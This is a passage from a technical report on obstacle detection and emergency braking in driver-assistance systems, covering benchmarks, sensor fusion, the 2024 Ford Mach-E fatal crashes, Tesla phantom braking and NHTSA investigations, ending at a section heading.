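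Results have improved a lot since then. The benchmark's object-level score, F1, counts misses and false alarms equally and reaches 100 when there are none. The best method scored 54.2 in 2021. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports 69.8 for the 2023 method Mask2Anomaly and further gains from adding a vision-language model. A method scoring 69.8 would still miss about 30 percent of obstacles if it made as many misses as false alarms.

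The pixel-level figures look much better. One common measure is the share of the road that a method flags by mistake when its threshold is low enough to find 95 percent of all obstacle pixels. The best method of 2021 flagged 0.8 percent. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) lists 0.05 percent for OoDDINO, from 2025, and 0.07 percent for its own method. In a picture from RoadObstacle21, 0.05 percent of the road is about 400 pixels. These would do no harm if they were scattered, but they could also form several false obstacles, because the benchmark's default filter keeps any patch of 50 pixels or more. Large obstacles also contain most of the obstacle pixels, so a method can find 95 percent of the pixels and miss many small objects completely.

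Researchers often train these methods by pasting strange objects, such as animals, into street scenes. The networks then learn to detect unfamiliar textures and may miss a familiar object in the wrong place, such as an overturned truck. Mu and colleagues instead trained their method, LARAD, on pictures in which they moved objects that belong in street scenes from the roadside onto the road. LARAD did very well on several benchmarks but less well on the small, isolated objects in a version of Lost and Found, where its false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection was 11.58 percent, compared with 0.54 percent for a method called PixOOD.

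PixOOD divides the picture into patches, compares each with stored examples of the known categories, and flags any patch that matches none of them. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) got a smaller version to process 75 frames per second on a computer of the kind used in vehicles, up from about 4. They also found a serious problem with the benchmarks, which score only the road area. On Lost and Found, the false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection was 1.81 percent for the road area and 70.49 percent for the whole picture. Buildings, trees and sky accounted for the difference.

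A car could ignore everything outside the road, but it has to find the road itself, whereas the benchmark supplies a hand-drawn outline. Two methods from 2026 search only the road. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes much of its advantage on small hazards to this filter. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) also does best on obstacles in the road and, by design, worse on scenes with anomalies elsewhere. But a truck lying across every lane hides the road, and software that looks for obstacles only where it has found road could then ignore the truck along with the buildings behind it.

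The benchmarks might not reveal such an error. RoadObstacle21 labels an object as an obstacle only if road surrounds it in the picture, so a truck blocking the full width of the road would not count. The dataset's obstacles are small, covering 0.1 percent of the picture on average, so the miss rates probably overstate how hard it is to find something as big as a truck.

Newer datasets fill other gaps. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) adds bad weather and more varied scenes. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) tests whether a method keeps detecting an obstacle from frame to frame, which is closer to what a car has to do than detecting obstacles in single images.

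### A piece of metal on a California highway

In September 2025 two Tesla shareholders who make online videos tried to drive from San Diego to Jacksonville, Florida, in a Model Y using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system. About 60 miles into the trip, at roughly 75 mph, the car ran over a piece of metal and briefly left the ground. The software neither braked nor swerved, according to InsideEVs. Nobody was hurt, but the impact sheared off a suspension bracket. CleanTechnica put the bill at $22,000 in *Coast-to-Coast Tesla Full Self-Driving Trip Comes With $22,000 Bill After 60 Miles* (2025).

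The press accounts draw on the drivers' videos and differ on what the object was. InsideEVs and CleanTechnica call it a metal ramp, Futurism's *Bumpy Road* calls it a girder, and Jalopnik calls it some kind of support beam. Electrek noted that the driver did not have his hands on the wheel. The passenger noticed the object early but first took it for roadkill, and the driver intervened only after the impact.

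Carscoops reports that the object was visible for about eight seconds. At 75 mph, a car travels 268 metres in that time, which is enough to stop even with the gentle braking of adaptive cruise control. But an object visible in a video may still be too small to measure. If this one was 15 centimetres high (a guess), it would have been little more than one pixel tall at 268 metres in Pinggera's camera. At 62 metres, the last point at which full braking could have stopped the car, it would have been between 5 and 6 pixels tall. Changing lanes, if the next lane was free, would have needed less room.

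The video does not show whether the software missed the object or detected it and judged it flat enough to drive over, but Tesla's internal record of the drive could. Drivers often make that judgement about roadkill, and Lost and Found treats objects under 5 centimetres as harmless. The failure does not seem to be a one-off, since Jalopnik cites a test by the car-review company Edmunds in which a 2026 Model Y on the latest software did not avoid debris and the tester had to steer around it.

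### Cameras alone, or cameras and lidar

The strongest technical argument for Tesla's reliance on cameras is its occupancy network, which produces the kind of 3D map usually associated with lidar. Cameras also have finer resolution than lidar and radar, which Pinggera and colleagues described in 2016 as accurate in distance but low in resolution and expensive.

The case for lidar is that it measures distance, which a camera system has to infer. MonoDepth failed on a fridge with no shadow, but the fridge would still reflect laser pulses. Lidar also fails for different reasons from cameras, so it can catch some of their errors. Li and colleagues' lidar search found far more of the large unusual objects in the KITTI scenes than a standard camera detector did. This is good evidence that lidar improves on a camera detector with a fixed list of categories, but weaker evidence that it improves on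 an occupancy network, which they did not test.

Tesla cites its customers' driving as evidence from the road. Its *Article 39*, a web page supporting its requests for regulatory exemptions, reports nearly 2 billion miles driven on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in 2025, with emergency braking activating 74 to 84 percent less often than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The difference may well reflect calmer driving. But emergency braking also doesn't activate when the cameras miss an obstacle, so this measure cannot reveal those misses. Tesla also compares supervised driving with manual driving, not cars with lidar to cars without it.

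Detecting an overturned truck in good light should not require lidar. At 100 metres the truck is 60 pixels tall in a good camera's image, and stereo or motion can locate it to within several metres if its edges are clear. The argument for lidar is stronger at night, when a camera may not detect any edges on a dark truck. Both sensors have little margin for detecting low debris at motorway speeds, because at 100 metres it spans only 3 or 4 pixels in the camera image and returns about 5 laser points.

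Public data do not show how often the extra sensor would prevent a crash. To investigate this, a carmaker could fit lidar to part of a fleet without connecting it to the brakes, and count the real obstacles that only one of the two systems detected. The carmaker would also have to count the false alarms each system would have caused.

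## How systems decide whether to brake for a stationary object

After a sensor detects something in the road, the software must decide whether to act on it. It estimates how likely the object is to be solid and in the car's path, then compares that estimate with the certainty each function requires. The best public evidence on this step comes from Ford's Mustang Mach-E, because one of the cars in the two fatal crashes of early 2024 stored its sensor-fusion system's output from the last two seconds before impact.

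### How fusion assigns confidence

The camera and the radar each produce a list of objects. Fusion software looks for pairs of reports that probably come from the same thing, such as a radar echo 80 metres away and a camera detection estimated at 84 metres in the same direction. If the difference is within the sensors' usual errors, the software treats the two reports as one object and predicts where it should be in the next scan. Its confidence in the object rises when both sensors find it there, and falls when a sensor that should have detected it does not.

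In terms of probability, each report changes the odds that the object is a stopped vehicle and not something harmless:

new odds = old odds × P(report, given a stopped vehicle) / P(report, given a harmless structure)

A sensor report is strong evidence of an obstacle if harmless structures rarely cause it. A camera detection labelled "car" is fairly strong evidence because bridges seldom look like cars. Stationary radar echoes are weak evidence because bridges, signs and barriers produce them all the time. Real products may use simpler scoring rules, but the camera detection is still better evidence than the radar echo.

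The Mach-E's fusion system rates its confidence in a detected vehicle from 0 to 5, according to the NTSB. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) requires a 5, while forward collision warning (FCW) has no minimum.

### Why most alarms for stationary objects would be false

The odds before any sensor report are very low, because a car passes so many structures for every vehicle standing in its lane. Here is an illustration with invented figures. In 100,000 km of driving, a car passes 50,000 roadside structures and meets one stopped vehicle. Its emergency braking system mistakes 1 structure in 10,000 for a hazard and recognises 90 percent of stopped vehicles. On average, it brakes wrongly

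50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5 times

and correctly 0.9 times. The share of these brakings that are correct is

0.9 / (0.9 + 5) ≈ 15 percent

Perfect detection would raise the share of correct brakings to only 17 percent. For half of the brakings to be correct, the system could mistake no more than about 1 structure in 56,000 for a stopped vehicle. Reducing false alarms would therefore do far more to make braking for stationary objects trustworthy than finding the last few stopped vehicles would.

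Requiring two sensors to agree is one way to reduce them. Suppose that the radar flags 90 percent of stopped vehicles and 1 structure in 100, while the camera flags 90 percent of stopped vehicles and 1 structure in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the same 100,000 km gives these averages:

| Evidence | Stopped vehicles flagged | Structures flagged | Chance that a flagged object is a stopped vehicle |
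|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, whatever the camera reports | 0.9 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Camera, whatever the radar reports | 0.9 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Radar and camera together | 0.81 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Radar only, with nothing from the camera | 0.09 | 499.5 | 0.02% |

In this example, a car that braked for every radar-only report would brake needlessly about 500 times to catch a stopped vehicle on 9 percent of such trips, so no manufacturer could sell it. The NTSB notes that manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle when only radar detects it.

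Requiring the sensors to agree raises the share of stopped vehicles the system misses from 10 percent to 19 percent. If darkness cuts the camera's detection rate to 30 percent, the two sensors agree on only 27 percent of stopped vehicles. At night, the software could give less weight to the camera's failure to detect an object, but the radar report would still be poor evidence on its own.

Real errors are not fully independent either. A bridge in a dip in the road might confuse both sensors at once, and requiring them to agree would then remove fewer false alarms than the table shows. The example also covers only stationary objects. Much of AEB's braking is for moving vehicles that slow down, where the radar can separate the target from the roadside and the odds are better from the start.

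### Why a warning needs less certainty than braking

How much certainty a function should require depends on what a mistake costs. Let *B* be the harm that acting prevents when the hazard is real, *C* the harm that acting causes when it is not, and *p* the probability that it is real. Acting is worthwhile if *p*·*B* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*C*, which means

p > C / (B + C)

If needless emergency braking does a quarter as much harm as correct braking prevents, the car should brake once *p*, the probability that the object is a stopped vehicle, exceeds 20 percent. If a needless chime does a hundredth as much harm as a timely warning prevents, the car should warn the driver once *p* exceeds about 1 percent. Under these assumptions, an object with a 15 percent chance of being a stopped vehicle should trigger a warning but not emergency braking.

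*B* can be large even when the car has no room left to stop. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that begins full braking 146 feet (45 metres) from a stationary vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph. The board cites a study of US crash data in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76 percent at 74 mph and under 1 percent at 39 mph. A car at 74 mph covers 146 feet in about 1.3 seconds, so a decision to brake that late can still save lives.

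A car could also respond with something between a chime and full braking, such as easing off the accelerator or braking gently while the software collects more evidence. A mistake would then do little harm, so under the formula the car could act on weaker evidence. But gentle braking has to start early to slow the car much, and sensors are least reliable at long range.

### Philadelphia, March 3, 2024

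At 3:16 a.m. a Ford Mach-E was driving north in hands-free mode at 71 to 72 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Roadworks had lowered the speed limit to 45 mph. According to the police, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around the two cars, lost control and hit the barriers.

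The Ford then ran into the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, and both cars struck a passing Toyota Corolla. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out. The Ford's driver had minor injuries.

The Ford's BlueCruise module stored the following data about the vehicle ahead, at intervals of 0.2 seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Ford's speed (mph) | Distance to the vehicle reported ahead | Sideways offset | Type | Confidence (0–5) | Warning requested |
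|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71.1 | 71 m | 4.65 m right | Moving | 0 | No |
| 1.8 | 71.0 | 71 m | 5.05 m right | Moving | 0 | No |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 70.7–71.5 | No vehicle | – | – | 0 | No |
| 0.4 | 71.7 | 15 m | 0.45 m left | Stationary | 0 | No |
| 0.2 | 72.0 | 8 m | 0.75 m left | Stationary | 0 | No |
| 0 | 72.3 | 0 m | 0.95 m left | Stationary | 0 | Yes |

The NTSB thinks the moving vehicle was the Genesis, already in the centre lane and just beyond the Elantra. Two seconds before impact, the system calculated a time to collision of 7.3 seconds with it. The Ford was actually 2 seconds from hitting the Elantra, which was about 209 feet (64 metres) ahead in the Ford's lane. For the next second the record contains no vehicle, while the gap to the Elantra shrank from about 51 metres to 19.

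The sensors may still have detected the Elantra. The Mach-E tracks several objects at once, but the module stores only the one that the software treats as the vehicle ahead, and the software may not have selected the Elantra. It could conceivably have misjudged the Mach-E's path, because the road curved to the right over a slight crest and the Elantra stood towards the left of the lane.

Although the camera system detected no threat, its picture from one second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 feet (30 metres) ahead, with what looks like a person on its left. The stored picture is only 160 by 120 pixels, and the software probably used a sharper one. The crash site was dark, with the nearest street lights 114 feet beyond it and 170 feet before it. Some of the Elantra's rear lights appear lit, but investigators could not rule out reflections from the Mach-E's headlights. The Corolla's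 driver remembered hazard lights. The person could not have triggered the brakes, because the Mach-E's pedestrian detection works only up to 50 mph, according to its manual.

The Elantra first appears in the record 0.4 seconds before impact, probably detected by radar alone, with a rating of 0. The module does not record whether the driver got the last-moment warning. The Genesis also had a rating of 0 while the system was tracking it, so the rating may measure how strongly an object justifies braking rather than the system's confidence that the object exists.

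Braking at that moment would have achieved little. Full braking at 1 g (9.8 m/s²) from 71 mph, over the recorded 49.2 feet (15 metres), leaves an impact speed of

√(31.7² − 2 × 9.8 × 15) ≈ 26.7 m/s ≈ 60 mph

Even this is optimistic, because the Ford covered only about 13 metres in its last 0.4 seconds and brakes need a moment to reach full force. The decision not to brake at 0.4 seconds therefore matters much less than the fact that the module had recorded no vehicle before then. Stopping from 71 mph at 1 g takes about 51 metres, and the Elantra was that far away 1.6 seconds before impact, when the module stored "no vehicle".

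The Ford's speed also rose slightly, from 70.7 to 72.3 mph in the last 1.2 seconds. This would fit cruise control with no vehicle to follow, though the change is small. The car was already going so fast that braking had little room to help. From 45 mph, full braking over the same 15 metres would have cut the impact speed to under 25 mph, and the NTSB concludes that the warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to help at the posted limit.

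The driver did nothing either. The driver-monitoring camera recorded her as looking through the windshield for the full five seconds, and the software rated her attentive with high confidence. But a still image shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment.

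The board could not establish when the Genesis changed lanes, so it is unclear whether this was a cut-out. The sight line was at least 524 feet (160 metres), or about 5 seconds at the Ford's speed, but the Genesis could have blocked the view for part of that time. An attentive driver might have taken the Genesis's swerve as a warning, but the recorded data contain no sign that the Ford's software treated it as one.

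### San Antonio, February 24, 2024

Eight days earlier, at 9:48 p.m., another Mach-E hit a stationary Honda CR-V in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. In some ways this was easier for the sensors. The road was straight, street lights lit every lane, and the sight line was 1,300 feet (nearly 400 metres), or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A Chevrolet driver had changed lanes to avoid the Honda, but she estimated that she did so 5 to 15 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB concluded that this was not a cut-out. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on.

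There is much less data on this crash. The BlueCruise module recorded nothing about it, and Ford suggested that the impact may have cut the module's power. There are no camera images, no confidence ratings, and no record of whether the car requested a warning. The airbag module did record that emergency braking was switched on but never requested.

The surviving data fit several explanations for the missing request. The NTSB takes it to mean that the system detected no hazard ahead. The Philadelphia data suggest that the system may instead have detected the Honda but given it too low a rating. The camera could also have missed the Honda while the radar detected it, or the radar software could have dropped the echo before fusion.

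The evidence about the driver is better. The car alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked mostly at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. His glances at the road totaled about a second at most (the report gives both 0.4 seconds and about 1 second). He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The monitoring software still classed him as attentive, because a glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to reset its timer.

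Ford told the NTSB that high speed, a stationary vehicle, manoeuvres by nearby vehicles and darkness can combine to keep the system's confidence too low to trigger automatic emergency braking. It would not expect the current generation of camera-and-radar systems to brake in such conditions. A driver could hardly have learned this from the Mach-E's manual, which stated that vehicle detection worked up to the car's top speed for both moving and stationary vehicles. The manual did warn that detection of vehicles without tail lights was limited at night. Testers had rated the system well, but at much lower speeds.

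### Ford's speed limit for stationary objects

The Mach-E's adaptive cruise control (ACC) follows a separate rule and does not respond to stationary vehicles at high speed. The NTSB puts the threshold at 65 mph. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), the document that opened investigation EA25001, found that Ford designed ACC not to respond to reported stationary objects at 62 mph or more. Neither agency explains the difference, but both cars were traveling well above 65 mph.

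The rule applies only to cruise control. These are the Mach-E's functions at 70 mph, with a stationary vehicle ahead:

| Function | Can it respond? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | No | The car's speed, however certain the detection |
| Forward collision warning | Yes | A detected threat, with no minimum confidence rating |
| Automatic emergency braking | Yes | The highest confidence rating, from camera and radar together |

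The two failures need different remedies. A better camera could raise the confidence rating enough for AEB to brake, but ACC would still ignore the stationary vehicle when travelling above ACC's own speed limit for responding to such vehicles. Removing that limit would let ACC slow down, but only for vehicles that the sensors recognise. Even below the limit, ACC brakes only if the sensors judge the object to be a hazard, and it may not brake during a sudden lane change.

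The limit may have contributed to the San Antonio crash. The fusion system reports vehicles up to 150 metres away. If it had recognised the Honda at that distance, braking at 3 m/s², typical of cruise control, would have slowed the Ford from about 75 mph to 33 mph by the time it reached the Honda. Emergency braking could have stopped it before impact. But nobody knows whether the sensors recognised the Honda at all, so the crash cannot confidently be blamed on the limit.

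Ford defends the limit as a guard against false alarms, and told the NTSB that it weighs this risk in line with the rest of the industry. The base-rate example supports the general concern about false alarms, but it does not justify a complete cut-off, because a vehicle that both sensors have clearly identified is much more likely to be real than a lone radar echo.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA25001, on January 17, 2025. The investigation covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. NHTSA reviewed 32 crashes and 2,004 non-crash reports. These also covered other Ford and Lincoln models with related systems. Besides the two fatal crashes, NHTSA found four frontal collisions with a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in the lane, two of which involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise.

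The 2,004 reports therefore do not all describe missed vehicles. NHTSA describes a trend among them of owners complaining that ACC did not respond to a stopped or slow vehicle, but it does not say how many did. In these accounts, the driver often had to brake hard, or Ford's collision-avoidance system intervened. Those interventions are evidence that AEB can work where ACC has not. According to NHTSA, limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speeds and at night appear to be factors in the collisions and in several near misses.

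In June 2025, NHTSA asked Ford for more information in *Information Request ID EA25001-01*, which defines the alleged defect as a failure "to avoid or mitigate a crash with a vehicle or object" ahead. The agency asked how lighting, tail lights, closing speed and the angle of the obstacle affect the system. It also asked Ford to justify any limit on braking that depends on speed or type of hazard, and to list the alternatives it considered. Ford's answers could show whether it considered gentler options, such as slowing slightly when the system is unsure about an object.

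Ford replied on August 6, 2025, and amended some of its answers on September 2 (Ford, 2025). Its table of incidents is confidential. The investigation appears to still be open as of October 2026, with no announced recall or closing report. After the NTSB's findings, CBT News reported that Ford would seriously consider the board's recommendations.

Ford has repeatedly said that BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system and that emergency braking supplements the driver, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford also told regulators only about three dozen of the 2,000 reports involved crashes, nine of them in hands-free mode. The company says the system is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, citing more than half a billion miles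 of use. That mileage cannot support the claim without the crash rate of comparable cars driven by hand.

The argument also depends mostly on the condition "if drivers pay attention," because a high threshold for braking is reasonable when an alert driver can respond to the hazards the system misses. Before it sold the system, Ford had reasons to doubt that drivers would pay attention. Confidential company documents from 2018 and 2019 describe test users who stopped watching the road or did not respond to warnings, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. In one Ford trial, which used General Motors' Super Cruise for comparison, 80 percent of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged, Jacobs writes. Ford says it then improved the displays and alerts and has found no sign of confusion since the launch.

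### Phantom braking

The opposite error has produced far more complaints. On February 16, 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022 that slowed sharply for no apparent reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the investigation, covers 695,000 cars and lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla. Presumably after removing duplicates, it gives a total of about 25,900 incidents, or one for every 27 cars.

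Many of the cars that braked for no apparent reason had no radar, so radar echoes from bridges cannot explain their phantom braking. A neural network that processes camera images can also misclassify a harmless pattern as an obstacle.

NHTSA closed the investigation on June 29, 2026. According to Quartz (2026), which cites Reuters, it did so because the demonstrated hazard was low and the number of reports had fallen steeply. The closing document lists no crashes or injuries, although such counts could omit a crash in which a following driver swerved or ran into someone else.

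On these figures, a needless braking event seems to do much less harm on average than a missed vehicle at highway speed. In the formula above, *C* is small compared with *B*, which is a reason to set the threshold lower than the top rating that Ford requires. But the Tesla figures come from cars whose makers and drivers had already found the false alarms tolerable. A system that braked for every doubtful echo would brake needlessly much more often, and possibly harder. Drivers who switched off emergency braking in annoyance would also lose its protection in the ordinary rear-end situations where it works well.

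A car that stops completely on a freeway is in far more danger than one that slows briefly. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), drawing on Electrek's work, describes two such deaths in October 2025. On October 6, at about 9:25 p.m., a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A semi-truck clipped it and knocked it into another, killing the 43-year-old driver. On October 31, just after 3 a.m., another 2020 Model 3 stopped on Loop 202 in Mesa, Arizona. A Ford F-350 pickup hit it from behind, killing the Tesla's driver.

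Tesla reported to the regulator that a driver-assistance system was verified as engaged in both cars and that both were at 0 mph. The cars may have stopped because of phantom braking. A Level 2 system can also stop a car on purpose when the driver does not respond to its alerts, as BlueCruise does if it cannot detect the lane lines. A mechanical fault or something the driver did could also have stopped the cars. Tesla blacked out the description of each crash and the software version as confidential business information, so the cause cannot be determined from the public record.

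## Short warning times and poor visibility

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) needs to detect an obstacle for long enough to confirm that it is real. If another vehicle hides the obstacle until the last moment, that time can shrink to a fraction of a second. Darkness, glare, fog and dust also shorten it, because the camera may not recognise the obstacle until the car is close.

### When the vehicle ahead leaves the lane

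Just before a cut-out, adaptive cruise control (ACC) is following a moving vehicle that its sensors have tracked for some time. Then the driver of that vehicle notices a stopped truck and changes lanes. ACC may keep following the departing vehicle for a moment, while part of the vehicle is still in the lane. Once ACC stops following it, the system treats the lane as empty and speeds up towards the set speed.

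When the camera gets a clear view of the truck, the software has no earlier detections to rely on. It has to detect the truck in several images, match it to a radar echo that resembles a signpost's, and determine that it is in the car's lane.

How long the truck is in view depends on the following gap and on how late the vehicle ahead swerves. If both vehicles travel at the same speed, then roughly

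time in view = following gap + time the vehicle ahead had left before hitting the truck

If a car is following 1.5 seconds behind a vehicle that leaves the lane half a second before reaching a stationary truck, the car has 2 seconds before it reaches the truck itself. At 70 mph, the truck is then 63 metres away, and full braking at 9 m/s² takes 54 metres. That leaves 8 or 9 metres, or about a quarter of a second, for the system to detect the truck and start braking. In that time, a camera running at 36 frames per second, the rate *PaniCar* lists for a Tesla Model 3, captures about nine frames.

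Small delays are costly from there on:

| Delay between the reveal and full braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 0.25 s | The car just stops |
| 0.5 s | 26 mph |
| 1 s | 46 mph |
| 1.5 s | 59 mph |

The last row also shows what an attentive driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would achieve by braking alone. But a driver can also steer, and may have had warning from brake lights further up the road, a view past the vehicle ahead, or a swerve ahead like the Genesis's in Philadelphia.

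A larger following gap helps most, because each extra second of gap keeps the hazard in view one second longer. One extra second would increase the quarter of a second to one and a quarter. Slowing down also helps. At 60 mph, a hazard that comes into view 2 seconds ahead leaves half a second to detect it and decide.

### Culver City, January 22, 2018

The best-documented cut-out happened at much lower speed. At about 8:40 a.m., a 2014 Tesla Model S on Autopilot was in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California, in heavy traffic. A fire truck stood diagonally across the lane because of an earlier crash on the other side of the freeway. The fire truck and a police vehicle on the shoulder both had their emergency lights on. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

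| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 to 4 | The Tesla follows a large SUV or pickup at a steady 21 mph, and the gap shrinks from 148 to 108 feet (45 to 33 m) |
| 4 to 3 | The vehicle ahead moves into the lane to the right |
| 3 to 0 | The Tesla finds no vehicle to follow and accelerates towards its set speed of 80 mph |
| 0.49 | The system detects a stationary object and warns the driver |
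| 0 | The Tesla hits the rear of the fire truck at 30.9 mph |

AEB did not activate, and the driver neither braked nor steered. Nobody was hurt, and the fire truck was empty.

The car had plenty of room to stop. If it gained speed steadily over the last three seconds, the fire truck was about 35 metres away when the acceleration began. From 21 mph, full braking takes 5 metres, and even ACC's gentle braking takes about 15. The cut-out alone therefore does not explain this crash. The system took roughly three seconds to detect the fire truck and sped up in the meantime. At the moment of the warning, the truck was still 6 or 7 metres away. Full braking at that point would have cut the impact speed to about 16 mph, and a car that had stayed at 21 mph could have stopped.

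As at Delray Beach, AEB required the camera and the radar to agree. Tesla told the NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes can delay or prevent classification, and a fire truck standing at an angle may well qualify. The radar software could also have discarded the truck's echo as roadside clutter. The camera's data were not available, so the cause of the three-second delay is unknown. Tesla's manual warned about stationary vehicles that appear when the vehicle ahead moves out of the lane, especially above 50 mph, but this car stayed well below that speed in the recorded final seconds.

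The driver said he was looking ahead and never saw the fire truck. A witness in the next lane thought the driver was looking down at a phone or another device. Below 25 mph, this version of Autopilot waited ten minutes before reminding a driver to hold the wheel, and it had detected no hands for the last 3 minutes 41 seconds before the crash. By the time of the report, a newer version would have warned him after two minutes. Levin and Beene (2019), in *Tesla’s Autopilot System Was Partly to Blame for 2018 Crash*, report that Tesla defended Autopilot and pointed to its adjusted warning intervals.

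### What darkness, glare, fog and dust do to the image

A camera pixel measures the photons that reach it during the exposure. The number varies randomly, typically by about √*N* for an average of *N* photons. This variation is 1 percent at 10,000 photons but 10 percent at 100, which can hide the small difference in brightness between a dark truck and the road behind it. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves across the picture.

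Headlights help mostly at short range because the light reaching an object falls with the square of its distance. A truck 100 metres away gets less than a third of the light it would get at 54 metres. Dipped headlights also point downwards, so the upper part of a truck may stay dark.

In glare, pixels that face the sun or a strong lamp reach their maximum and record no detail. Light that scatters in the lens or on a dirty windscreen also brightens the rest of the picture, which lowers contrast. Suppose a truck has a brightness of 60 and the road behind it 40. Their contrast, the difference divided by the sum, is 20 percent. If scattered light adds 200 to both, the contrast falls to 4 percent.

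The driver in Culver City told investigators that Autopilot worked poorly when he was driving towards the sun, so he would not normally use it then, according to NTSB's *Factual Report of Investigation* (2019). That is one owner's impression, but he otherwise called the system reliable.

Fog and dust scatter light along the whole path between the object and the camera, so the loss grows with distance. By one common definition, visibility is the distance at which contrast has fallen to 5 percent of its original value. At other distances,

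remaining contrast = 0.05^(distance / visibility)

| Distance to the truck | Visibility 500 m | Visibility 200 m | Visibility 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 m (full braking from 70 mph) | 72% | 45% | 20% |
| 100 m | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 180 m (gentle braking from 70 mph) | 34% | 7% | 0.5% |

In fog, a car has no chance to brake gently first and must rely on emergency braking. Dust has the same effect, but it often comes in patches, so a car can go from clear air into a cloud within a second or two.

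Fog, dust and darkness make edges and details fainter, so an object detector's confidence score for a truck can drop below the cut-off. More training pictures taken in fog or at night would help the network use faint details, but cannot restore detail the camera did not record. Radar waves are long enough to pass through fog and dust with little loss, and radar needs no daylight.

### NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving

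A system that detects poor camera visibility can warn the driver or slow down. Suppose fog cuts the distance at which the camera recognises a stopped vehicle to 60 metres. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react can stop within that distance from about 49 mph, and an emergency braking system that needs half a second can do so from about 64 mph, but neither can from 70 mph.

Tesla introduced software for this purpose, called degradation detection, when it began to drop radar in 2021. NHTSA opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility in October 2024, based on four crash reports. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on March 18, 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers 3,203,754 cars and lists nine crashes, including one that killed a person and another that injured one.

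In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. The alleged defect is the missing or late warning, but in each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the degradation software on June 28, 2024, a day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

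Nine crashes are very few for 3.2 million cars, but NHTSA believes crashes may have been under-reported. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying them consistently. NHTSA plans to analyse six more recent incidents. The count cannot show whether FSD does better or worse than people, who also crash in fog and low sun.

In April 2025 Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability and claimed that it eliminates the loss of performance in glare. NHTSA noted this claim when it closed the preliminary stage of its investigation. Working from the sensor's raw counts could plausibly recover faint detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not recover detail from a pixel that had already reached its maximum or undo the scattering of light in fog.

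In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on July 2, NHTSA asks Tesla for a technical description of that capability and for test results. The agency defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition because wipers and headlights deal with them, and bright light may too if adjusting the exposure is enough. NHTSA wants the maximum distances at which the system detects an object and at which it classifies one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those figures would show how much each condition reduces the distance available for stopping.

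Other NHTSA questions concern the trade-off between warning drivers and annoying them. The agency asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. It also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more missed detections.

NHTSA has requested all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public. NHTSA also quotes Tesla's advertising, including the claim in one post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether that claim is accurate.

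An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but Tesla asked for more time to compile the material. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 answers, including those on the radar document, photon counting and the individual crashes. The case still appeared to be open in mid-October 2026, with no recall announced.

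### Flashing lights, flares and cones

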